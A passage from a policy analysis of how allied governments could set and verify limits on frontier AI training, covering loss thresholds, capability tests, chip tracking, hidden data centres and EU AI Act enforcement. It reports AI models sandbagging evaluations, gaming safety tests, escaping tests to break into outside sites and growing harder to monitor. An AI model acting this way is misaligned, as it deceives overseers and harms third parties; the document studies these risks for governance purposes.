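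Altman and Brockman did suggest a yardstick, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had set out eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next fragment a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, while a probability of one quarter gives a perplexity of 4. OpenAI uses the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Laboratories could, for example, agree not to go below 0.70 until their monitoring had reached some milestone.

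This has an advantage over compute because the limit still applies at 0.70 even if better algorithms let a developer reach that level with a tenth of the chips. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, made much the same point in a comment that appears in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit because it ignores reinforcement learning. The best evidence came from OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the losses beside each model's score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities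 Index, which combines many tests:

| Model | Loss after the first phase of training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the strongest of the four. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a high loss may still be strong.

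凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes two further objections from Kaplan. Developers could easily adjust their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as good. A limit on the first phase would also push them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for that phase and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The naval powers reacted similarly to the Washington treaty. Unable to build new battleships, they competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number, until a second treaty in 1930 restricted those too.

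The biggest problem for governments may be comparing developers' results. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and Anthropic uses different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. An inspector would need a common text that no developer had trained on, and would have to keep it secret from them all. That seems feasible, but nobody has done it yet. Perplexity would be useful as one of several measures. Kaplan takes roughly this view and wants to track it alongside a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

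### Testing what a model can do

Capability triggers are the most directly tied to the danger. Extra duties apply if tests show that a model can, for instance, guide a novice through making a pathogen or break into a well-defended network. The developer usually runs the tests, sometimes with a public institute or a hired evaluator.

A model that passes a capability test has the ability being tested, but one that fails may only have lacked the right tools, instructions or time. The result also depends on how hard the testers tried. A company that profits from a low score has little reason to keep trying, so somebody else has to set the minimum effort, including how many attempts the model gets and how much compute it can use.

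The model may also behave differently in a test. In 2024 Apollo Research, a British evaluation group, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet arithmetic questions and let it find a document about the consequences of its score. It answered nearly all the questions correctly when a high score would lead to deployment, but only about a third when a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill. A company could produce the same effect on purpose. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions during it. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors must confirm that the model tested is the one in use, and warn that evaluation is still a young science.

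Tests before release also miss a company's internal use of its models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above the best one Anthropic sells. To cover such models, testing would have to take place at set points during training and again before a company first used a model internally.

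### Rules about behaviour

Duties of conduct require developers to take or avoid certain actions. Baker and colleagues give the example of requiring developers to test how much a new model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction and, if the risk looks unmanageable, to reduce it before wide deployment. Inspectors check dates, logs and reports, so they can identify a missing report without a theory of intelligence.

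A company can do everything on the list and still build something dangerous. If the rule has no pass mark, the company can run the test, record an alarming result and go ahead. Scher and Thiergart think an ideal agreement might require international approval of a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. They used compute thresholds instead because researchers do not yet understand safety well enough to say what such a case should contain.

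A ban on a type of research is harder to police. If the parties forbid AI systems from building their own successors, an engineer who asks a model to fix a bug in the training code is presumably within the rule, while a thousand agents designing the next model without supervision are not. Most real work falls between these two cases. Amodei's waiting period replaces part of this judgment with a fixed length of time, but the parties could still dispute what counts as a new model or as improving one.

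Better figures might help, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. But when METR assessed the first at Anthropic in October, the company redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, because it could have helped competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could therefore give its main conclusions about risk but not the basis for them. That may satisfy a public that trusts METR, but a government that has to cut off an ally's chip supplies will want to see more of the evidence.

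### Defining superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence has to define something that does not exist yet. The Future of Life Institute, whose October 2025 statement called for such a ban, described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Inspectors could not apply this definition, because models improve unevenly. A company could always point to some ordinary task that its model does badly, even if it outclassed everyone at hacking and AI research. Miotti's definition, AI able to overpower humanity, is closer to the danger. But whether a model meets it depends on humanity's defences as well as on the model, and a conclusive test would be too dangerous to run.

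OpenAI's phrase "relative to people" ties its limits to human abilities. Constantin says the limits could loosen as those abilities grow. If they include what people can do with AI's help, each stronger model would raise them and so help to justify building the next.

A treaty can still work with a vague definition. The NPT does not define a nuclear weapon, and its inspectors look for diverted uranium and plutonium, which a country needs long before it has a bomb. A ban on superintelligence could state its aim in general terms and set measurable limits well below superintelligence, for example on training compute or tested skill at AI research. Those limits would also block some useful, harmless systems, and the parties would have to agree on how much of that loss to accept.

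### Changing the number without reopening the treaty

Any number will go out of date, so the procedure for changing it may matter more than its starting value. Ordinary amendments are slow because each country has to ratify them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a faster procedure, called an adjustment, for tightening the timetable for any chemical already on its list. Members try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough if it includes most of the developing countries and most of the others that vote. The change binds every member about six months later. In 1992 members used an adjustment to bring forward the end of CFC production in rich countries from 2000 to 1996. Adding a new group of chemicals still requires an amendment, and the United States took six years to ratify the one that added HFCs.

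The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps its lists of chemicals in a technical annex. If the OPCW's executive council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days later without ratification. If a member objects, the full conference decides. After an attack with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members added Novichok agents to the annex. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. A compute cap becomes ten times looser in about the same time. The annex procedure therefore suits definitions and test methods better than a threshold that has to move every year.

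The allies could borrow the EU's procedure for changing the threshold. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure on its own authority unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. Washington would probably insist on a right to opt out, like the one members of the International Whaling Commission have. Norway objected to the whaling moratorium of 1982 and still hunts whales commercially. An opt-out in an AI agreement would let the United States, which has the most frontier companies, decline each tighter limit.

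The parties could also write the decline into the treaty, so that the cap halved every eight months unless a majority voted to stop it. A deadlock would then tighten the rule instead of weakening it, as with the snapback in the Iran deal. But after six years the schedule would lower a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP to about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which seven of the example chips could exceed in 90 days. A limit that low would cover university departments and small firms, far too many for any inspectorate to monitor. A cap on compute can probably give the parties several years, which they would have to use to develop tests and rules of conduct that could replace it.

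## Detecting forbidden AI development

Inspectors who enforce a limit on training must check that each declared data centre did only the work its owner reported, and must also find any chips that the owner never declared. Baker and colleagues rightly treat these as separate problems, because a meter attached to a known computer cannot reveal an unknown one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight detailed proposals for AI agreements, but found that they covered monitoring known chips more than finding hidden ones.

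### Counting chips

Manufacturers would enter the serial number of each AI chip in a register at the factory, and each owner would report where the chip is and who buys it next. Inspectors would compare the register with the chips in data centers to learn how much compute each country has and where, though not what anyone does with it. New production would be fairly easy to track because few companies make the chips and their memory.

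No international register of AI chips exists yet, so inspectors would have to begin with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to smaller companies or unknown owners. Further investigation might still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000.

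Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because there are few chip factories and several small data centres can work together as one. If every new chip were registered, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when a country joined the agreement.

A chip could also help to prove its location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would put the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret digital key, but an owner who extracted the key could have another device answer instead. Scher and Thiergart think chips will probably need better security before governments can rely on this method. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location software, but owners can choose not to install it.

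### Searching from outside

Data centres use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power at night than during the day. An inspector could find such a load in a utility's records and then look for the cooling equipment in satellite images. Neither the records nor the images would show what the computers were doing, and some factories and cryptocurrency mines use power just as steadily.

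Satellite searches already work well for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Cooling explains much of the difference. A building for 10,000 chips covers about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are rare on buildings that small. A building for 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

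A government could also put the chips inside a large industrial site, where their power use would be less conspicuous. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates how many American sites could host such an "island". A group of 2,000 chips would draw 3.3 megawatts, and fewer than 1,000 sites use enough power for that to be less than a fifth of their total. If there were exactly 1,000, inspectors choosing at random would need 950 visits for a 95% chance of finding a single island. Splitting the project among ten sites would make each island harder to notice, but inspectors would then need only about 260 visits for the same chance of finding at least one.

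### Inspectors and devices in the data centre

Once inside, inspectors can count the chips, check serial numbers and install cameras to make sure that no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart say this could start immediately if governments allowed it. Such inspections are the clearest support for their view that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, since a government that does not trust a chip's reported location can send someone to check it.

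An inspector can't tell by looking at a rack whether it is training a model or answering customers, but inspectors with access can limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. A written answer to a customer is a few kilobytes, while an update to a model with 400 billion weights can be 800 gigabytes, which would take almost two hours to send at one gigabit per second. Large training runs would therefore become very slow, but customers would hardly notice. The two researchers think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. As a last resort, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stay off.

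Inspectors need some way to observe the computations if the owner is to keep using the chips freely. Security features in the chips could keep a protected log of the work they do. Separate devices could copy the data that passes between chips or measure the chips' power use. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed serious technical and security problems for devices of this kind.

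Simple power meters have since looked more promising. During training, chips repeatedly calculate and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) searches for this rhythm, and in tests it detected most disguised training runs within a day. This is encouraging because Scher and Thiergart had expected work to be difficult to classify by power use when a government was trying to hide it. However, a government would have much longer to refine its disguise than the researchers did. Inspectors also can't tell from a meter whether the developer has tested the model or what the model can do.

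### Checking a training run without seeing the model

A company will not hand its weights to a foreign inspector who might leak them. Inspectors could instead use hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of files. Any change to a file changes its hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A check could go as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights at 10,000 points and gives the inspectors a hash of each version, with hashes of the code and training data.
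2. After training, the inspectors choose 100 of the stretches between those points at random.
3. The developer loads the files for these stretches onto a small cluster that both sides have examined and disconnected from other networks.
4. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, repeats the training for each stretch and compares the result with the next saved version.
5. The inspectors learn only whether the results match. The operators then erase the files while both sides watch.

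If inspectors checked 100 randomly chosen stretches of a training run and the developer had falsified 3% of all stretches, they would have about a 95% chance of choosing at least one falsified stretch (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Repeating 1% of a 90-day run on 10,000 chips would take a 500-chip cluster 18 days. But nobody has built a cluster that rival governments both trust, and a developer might prepare code or data specifically to fool the check. Chips also do not always produce the same result twice, so inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

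Inspectors also have to add up the chip-hours, because a data centre that accurately reports one training run could have done another on the same chips. Suppose they can explain 97% of what 10,000 chips could have done in 90 days. The remaining 3% is enough for about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just below the cap of 10²⁴ in the strictest draft treaty. With 100,000 chips, the same 3% would be enough for about nine times the cap. The accounts for a large data centre therefore have to be much more exact than those for a small one.

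*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a check at the connection between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would record a hash and a time for all data passing through. On request, the owner would have to show that the declared work accounts for this traffic. The proposal doesn't cover undeclared data centres.

Cryptographers are also working on proofs that would make it unnecessary to rerun anything. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve, with which a company can commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given answer. FlashProve does not cover training. Such proofs can keep the weights secret, and evaluators could use them to confirm that a company's customers get the same model the evaluators tested. According to Pogorelec's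 *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the proofs add 70 to 95 times the cost of the answer. If inspectors chose one answer in a thousand at random for the company to prove, it would spend 7% to 9.5% more.

Protecting secrets is easier between allies than between rivals. American companies design most of the chips that a shared cluster would use, and China would suspect that American intelligence had tampered with them. Germany has less reason to worry and already runs much of its government on American technology. NATO members also have procedures for recognising one another's security clearances. If a technical check failed, they could let a few cleared inspectors see the sensitive files and prosecute anyone who leaked them. Inspectors could still take commercial secrets to a competitor, so the allies might also have to bar them from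 joining one for some years.

### Staff, whistleblowers and spies

An engineer on a secret project can tell inspectors where it is and who ordered it, information that no meter can provide. A whistleblower programme needs a confidential channel and legal protection, while interviews require little more than the right to question staff in private and compare their accounts. Baker and colleagues consider both methods relatively simple. They suggest limiting what staff may report, and to whom, to protect unrelated secrets. They add that better lie detection might help interviewers but would be open to abuse.

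Whether insiders report a secret project depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If 50 people know about a hidden data centre and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. With 200 people it is 87%. As AI agents do more of the research, a secret project may need fewer people. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for the models of 2024 after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for more advanced ones. A cheating government could also try to train a model that doesn't refuse.

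Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, break into networks and recruit informants without the target government's permission. Other countries often cannot check the agencies' findings, and publishing the evidence might expose its source. Spying on allies also causes political damage, as the United States found in 2013 when German officials said American intelligence might have monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

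### The six layers together

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six "layers" and treat satellite images and public information as supplements. They think any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance on its own, so a government would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected.

| Layer | Main weakness | What can make up for it | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The supplier or owner may have tampered with them; older chips may lack them | Separate devices that both sides have examined | Basic versions are common but not secure enough against a determined state |
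| Devices that copy data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Power meters, which need no access to the data | No |
| Power meters and other sensors, with partial reruns of the work | A developer might fake code or data to pass the rerun | Chip logs and copies of the data between chips | Tests only |
| Whistleblowers | Few people may know, and they may be loyal | Devices that do not depend on loyalty | Yes, with uncertain results |
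| Interviews | People may lie successfully | Physical records and other witnesses | Yes, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Other governments may doubt the evidence | An inspection of the suspected site | Yes, with uncertain results |

If a government never declares the chips, the layers are less independent than they appear in the table. Nobody can attach a meter to an undiscovered chip, so the search would depend mainly on people, intelligence and satellites.

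Scher and Thiergart sound more hopeful than Baker and colleagues, mostly because they consider what countries could verify if governments let inspectors in. With that access, they think countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed to do so very soon, although the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research first. Baker and colleagues want methods that protect secrets and still work against a state determined to cheat. The technical layers of verification do not yet meet that standard, but the human layers could give some assurance with little preparation. The allies could therefore start with inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers, and add devices as they became reliable.

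### A hidden sixth data centre

Suppose Canada and its allies agree on a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. Canada declares five data centres and hides a sixth, with 10,000 H100 chips, in a converted warehouse. At the rate in the earlier calculation, the hidden cluster passes the cap after 29 days and reaches three times the cap after 90.

| Signal | When it could appear | Why inspectors might miss it |
|---|---|---|
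| Chips missing from the declared sites | At the next stocktaking, perhaps within three months | Canada bought the chips before the register began |
| Cooling equipment in satellite images | During construction, before training starts | The equipment resembles that of its neighbours |
| A new, steady load of about 10 megawatts | On the first monthly electricity record | A large factory shares the supply, or the site generates its own power |
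| A report from one of 50 staff | About a 12% chance during a 90-day run | Everyone stays silent |
| Intercepted messages or an informant | At any time | No agency is looking |

Inspectors could also visit sites at random. If Canada has 200 buildings with enough power and space, and inspectors visit ten a week, they have a 21% chance of reaching the one that holds the cluster before it passes the cap, and a 64% chance within the full 90 days. They would need 19 weeks for a 95% chance. Ten visits a week in one country is ambitious.

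The allies' chances are much better if they start looking during construction. In 2024 xAI took 122 days to convert a former factory in Memphis and start using its first 100,000 chips. If Canada needed as long, it would pass the cap about 151 days after work began. Inspectors would have visited all 200 buildings in 140 days, though they would have to recognise an unfinished data centre. They would not have this extra time if a warehouse was already running when the agreement began, so the first declaration is the most important one to check.

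The allies can deter Canada without being nearly certain of catching it. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* applies a version of the earlier deterrence rule in which a government that is caught also loses the gain. With the earlier figures of a $10 billion gain and a $30 billion penalty, a detection chance above 25% would be enough. The chance that random visits find the warehouse is slightly below 25% by day 29 and far above it by day 90. But if inspectors find the warehouse after training has finished, the weights will already exist and Canada may have copied them. If the danger is loss of control, the allies may reasonably want a much higher chance of detection than deterrence requires.

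### Small runs, scattered runs and military laboratories

Detection becomes harder as the limit gets stricter. The 100 chips in a container could exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 290 days, and the container has no distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to become impossible as the limit falls. They do not think inspectors can rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government actively conceals it, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Their figure of 10 megawatts for satellite detection comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

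A developer can also spread one training run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres, since several with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. The traffic between the sites might reveal the project, but researchers keep finding ways to train with less of it. Reinforcement learning is also harder to detect because much of it can look like ordinary use by customers.

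Hidden chips lose value as they wear out and newer ones overtake them, so a register would become more complete each year. But better algorithms make the remaining chips more useful, which is one reason to monitor research as well as hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including ways to find covert projects and to monitor organisations known to do high-risk work. Monitoring researchers' work this closely would be more intrusive than counting chips, and better algorithms can come from small teams.

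*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or images could reveal data centres hidden on the seabed. It is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale frontier training needs, and an ordinary building on a closed military base seems a more immediate concern.

Governments usually keep foreign inspectors out of military and intelligence sites. If an AI agreement exempts these sites, a government can move forbidden work there and evade several detection methods, including random visits, interviews and possibly checks of electricity records. As a partial solution, governments could declare the number of chips at each site and let inspectors check deliveries and measure power use from outside the secure area. Inspectors would learn roughly how much computing took place but not its purpose. Washington might allow close allies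 to carry out these checks, though this would be a major concession.

### What METR could conclude from Anthropic's report

Inspectors can check how a company used its chips, but whether the resulting model is safe is a matter of judgment. METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the best evidence of how much outsiders can establish about a model's safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (unintended aims) that the company had missed.

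Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relying solely on the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

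So experts can find serious gaps in a company's reasoning from its own documents, and they will publish unwelcome conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it made no redactions. The review is much weaker evidence that outsiders would catch a company that lied, because Anthropic had written everything the reviewers read. Like the nuclear inspectors in Iraq in the 1980s, they could assess only what they were shown. Jurkovic and colleagues themselves call the review "relatively lightweight".

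METR now has more access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff have been working at Anthropic since October and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but METR can disclose that this has happened and whether the missing material mattered. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

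In November METR used its wider access to examine another part of the August report, on AI that does AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. These warnings are useful, but a government would struggle to justify heavy penalties on the grounds that a breach was "plausible".

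More access will not fully solve this. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. A model may do well on a safety test because its training taught it to game the test. Cotra therefore worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and wants the evidence itself to be more open. Until the science improves, the allies could more safely base penalties on facts that evaluators can establish, such as whether a company tested a model before using it internally, than on the evaluators' overall judgment of the model's risk.

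Google, Meta and OpenAI have also accepted outside reviewers. They and Anthropic voluntarily took part in the pilot assessment that METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

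## Binding AI companies through national law

A company that voluntarily admits outside reviewers can also dismiss them, and only a law can prevent that. A treaty is not enough by itself because it binds the governments that join it, not the companies on their territory. Each government has to turn the agreed limit into a domestic rule before its officials can enforce it on a developer.

A government's ability to enforce a limit depends on which people, assets and markets it has power over. Suppose a Californian company trains a model in a data centre in Quebec and plans to sell it in Germany. The United States has power over the company, its managers and its bank accounts. Canada has power over the building, the chips and the electricity. Germany, through the EU, controls only the company's access to European customers. If the training run breaks an agreed limit, American or Canadian officials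 could stop it, while the EU could only make the finished model less profitable.

### From a signed treaty to a stopped training run

If Canada had signed a treaty that capped training runs, its officials could stop the run in Quebec only after several steps:

1. The government ratifies the treaty, which binds Canada but not yet the company.
2. Parliament passes a law that forbids training above the cap, names a regulator and sets penalties.
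3. The regulator learns of the run, from a compulsory report or an inspection, and collects evidence.
4. It orders the company to stop and the data centre to shut down the chips.
5. If they refuse, it asks a court to fine them or to authorise the police to seize the equipment.

Applying a ratified treaty to companies can take years. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law applying it to American companies until October 1998, and international inspectors first visited American commercial plants in 2000.

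Without a national law to implement it, a treaty may have no effect inside a country. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners, because police had not told them of their right to help from their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that neither the ruling nor the president's instruction bound Texas without a law from Congress, and Texas executed one of the prisoners that August. A frontier company could use the same argument against an AI treaty that Congress had not put into law.

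### Duties and powers under the EU's AI Act

No Western ally has a law that forbids training above a set level. The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest, since it gives officials real powers over the companies that build the most capable models. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk", which the EU presumes above a certain amount of training compute, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross that line. It must also:

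- test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, among them loss of control;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed and Meta has refused to sign. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that signatories may continue developing a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. This is the EU's nearest equivalent to a rule that stops a training run, but the company is the first to judge whether the risks are acceptable.

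The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. The EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone some duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027. While the amendment was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that it would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

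The office can inspect a company much more closely than the voluntary testing institutes can. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), it can demand access to a model's weights, source code and host computers, including every kind of access employees have. It can make the company switch off logs that would record the inspectors' actions. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they had a contract with any developer in the previous year, which could count against METR staff who now work inside Anthropic.

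If the office finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce that risk. The strongest measures in the European Commission's *Article 93* are to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings. None of these provisions expressly allows the Commission to halt a training run. A company could withdraw a model from Europe and continue training and using it in California.

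Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). A company that sells €50 billion a year would pay at most €1.5 billion, about 11 days of sales, which it might accept in exchange for a large lead. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU, a year's exclusion from that market would cost it €10 billion in sales. Exclusion is the stronger threat, but it would also hurt European customers.

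### The first four months of enforcement

The European Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. It quickly used the mildest of these powers. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. By early September more than 30 companies had received a request (Mills, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, 2026).

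The European Commission took a harder tone after the summer's incidents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get their house in order and added that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission also admitted that OpenAI had failed to file a compulsory report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a site that distributes software (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). That failure is a clearer breach than most of the summer's incidents because the duty to report is simple to apply.

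In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the break-ins after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, but the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

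The strongest AI law among the allies led to letters but no fines or orders in its first four months. That is a normal pace for a European regulator. Before fining a company, the regulator must send it preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply and let it see the case file on request. The company can then challenge the fine in court.

Staffing is a more worrying limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. It also signed an open letter warning that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. The signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

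### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

The European Commission may lose its first big case under the EU's AI Act on a question of scope. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic were running tests when their agents broke into other organisations, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover those incidents. The Commission, however, told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

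The article also provides that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, to collect data. An agent's escape fits that definition badly, even if the agent was inside Hugging Face's servers and therefore in the real world. The Commission has a better argument if the agents ran on models that were already for sale, because the exclusion ends once a model is on the market. It could also treat the break-ins as evidence that a company had assessed its risks poorly. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, since the Act is product law and centres on the moment of sale.

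Pistillo argues that the Act probably covers a company's internal use of a finished model, because the law applies when a developer supplies a system "for own use in the Union". On this reading, the Act covers a model that helps staff in Dublin with their accounts, but not a model built and used solely for scientific research. That exception could exclude the most sensitive use, which is using a model to design its successor. Pistillo presents the issue as open, and no court has settled it.

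### How Washington has responded to the Act

The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are, and most foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU. American companies must therefore comply if they want European customers, but they can also choose not to release their models there. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from Europe because it considered the rules too unpredictable. A developer that withheld its most dangerous model would avoid most of the Act, and Europeans would still be exposed to an agent that escaped from its laboratory.

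American officials have opposed European digital regulation in general. Vice President JD Vance warned at a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive rules could kill the AI industry. In December 2025 the US trade representative threatened to restrict European service companies, naming Mistral and SAP among others, in response to EU fines and rules for American technology firms. That dispute was mostly about social media and competition, so Washington would not necessarily retaliate over AI safety. Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic would test whether it does.

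The European Commission hopes Congress will be more receptive. After the Democrats won both houses in November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said working with Congress was a chance to discuss global AI rules but would take time, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

### Federal review and state laws in the United States

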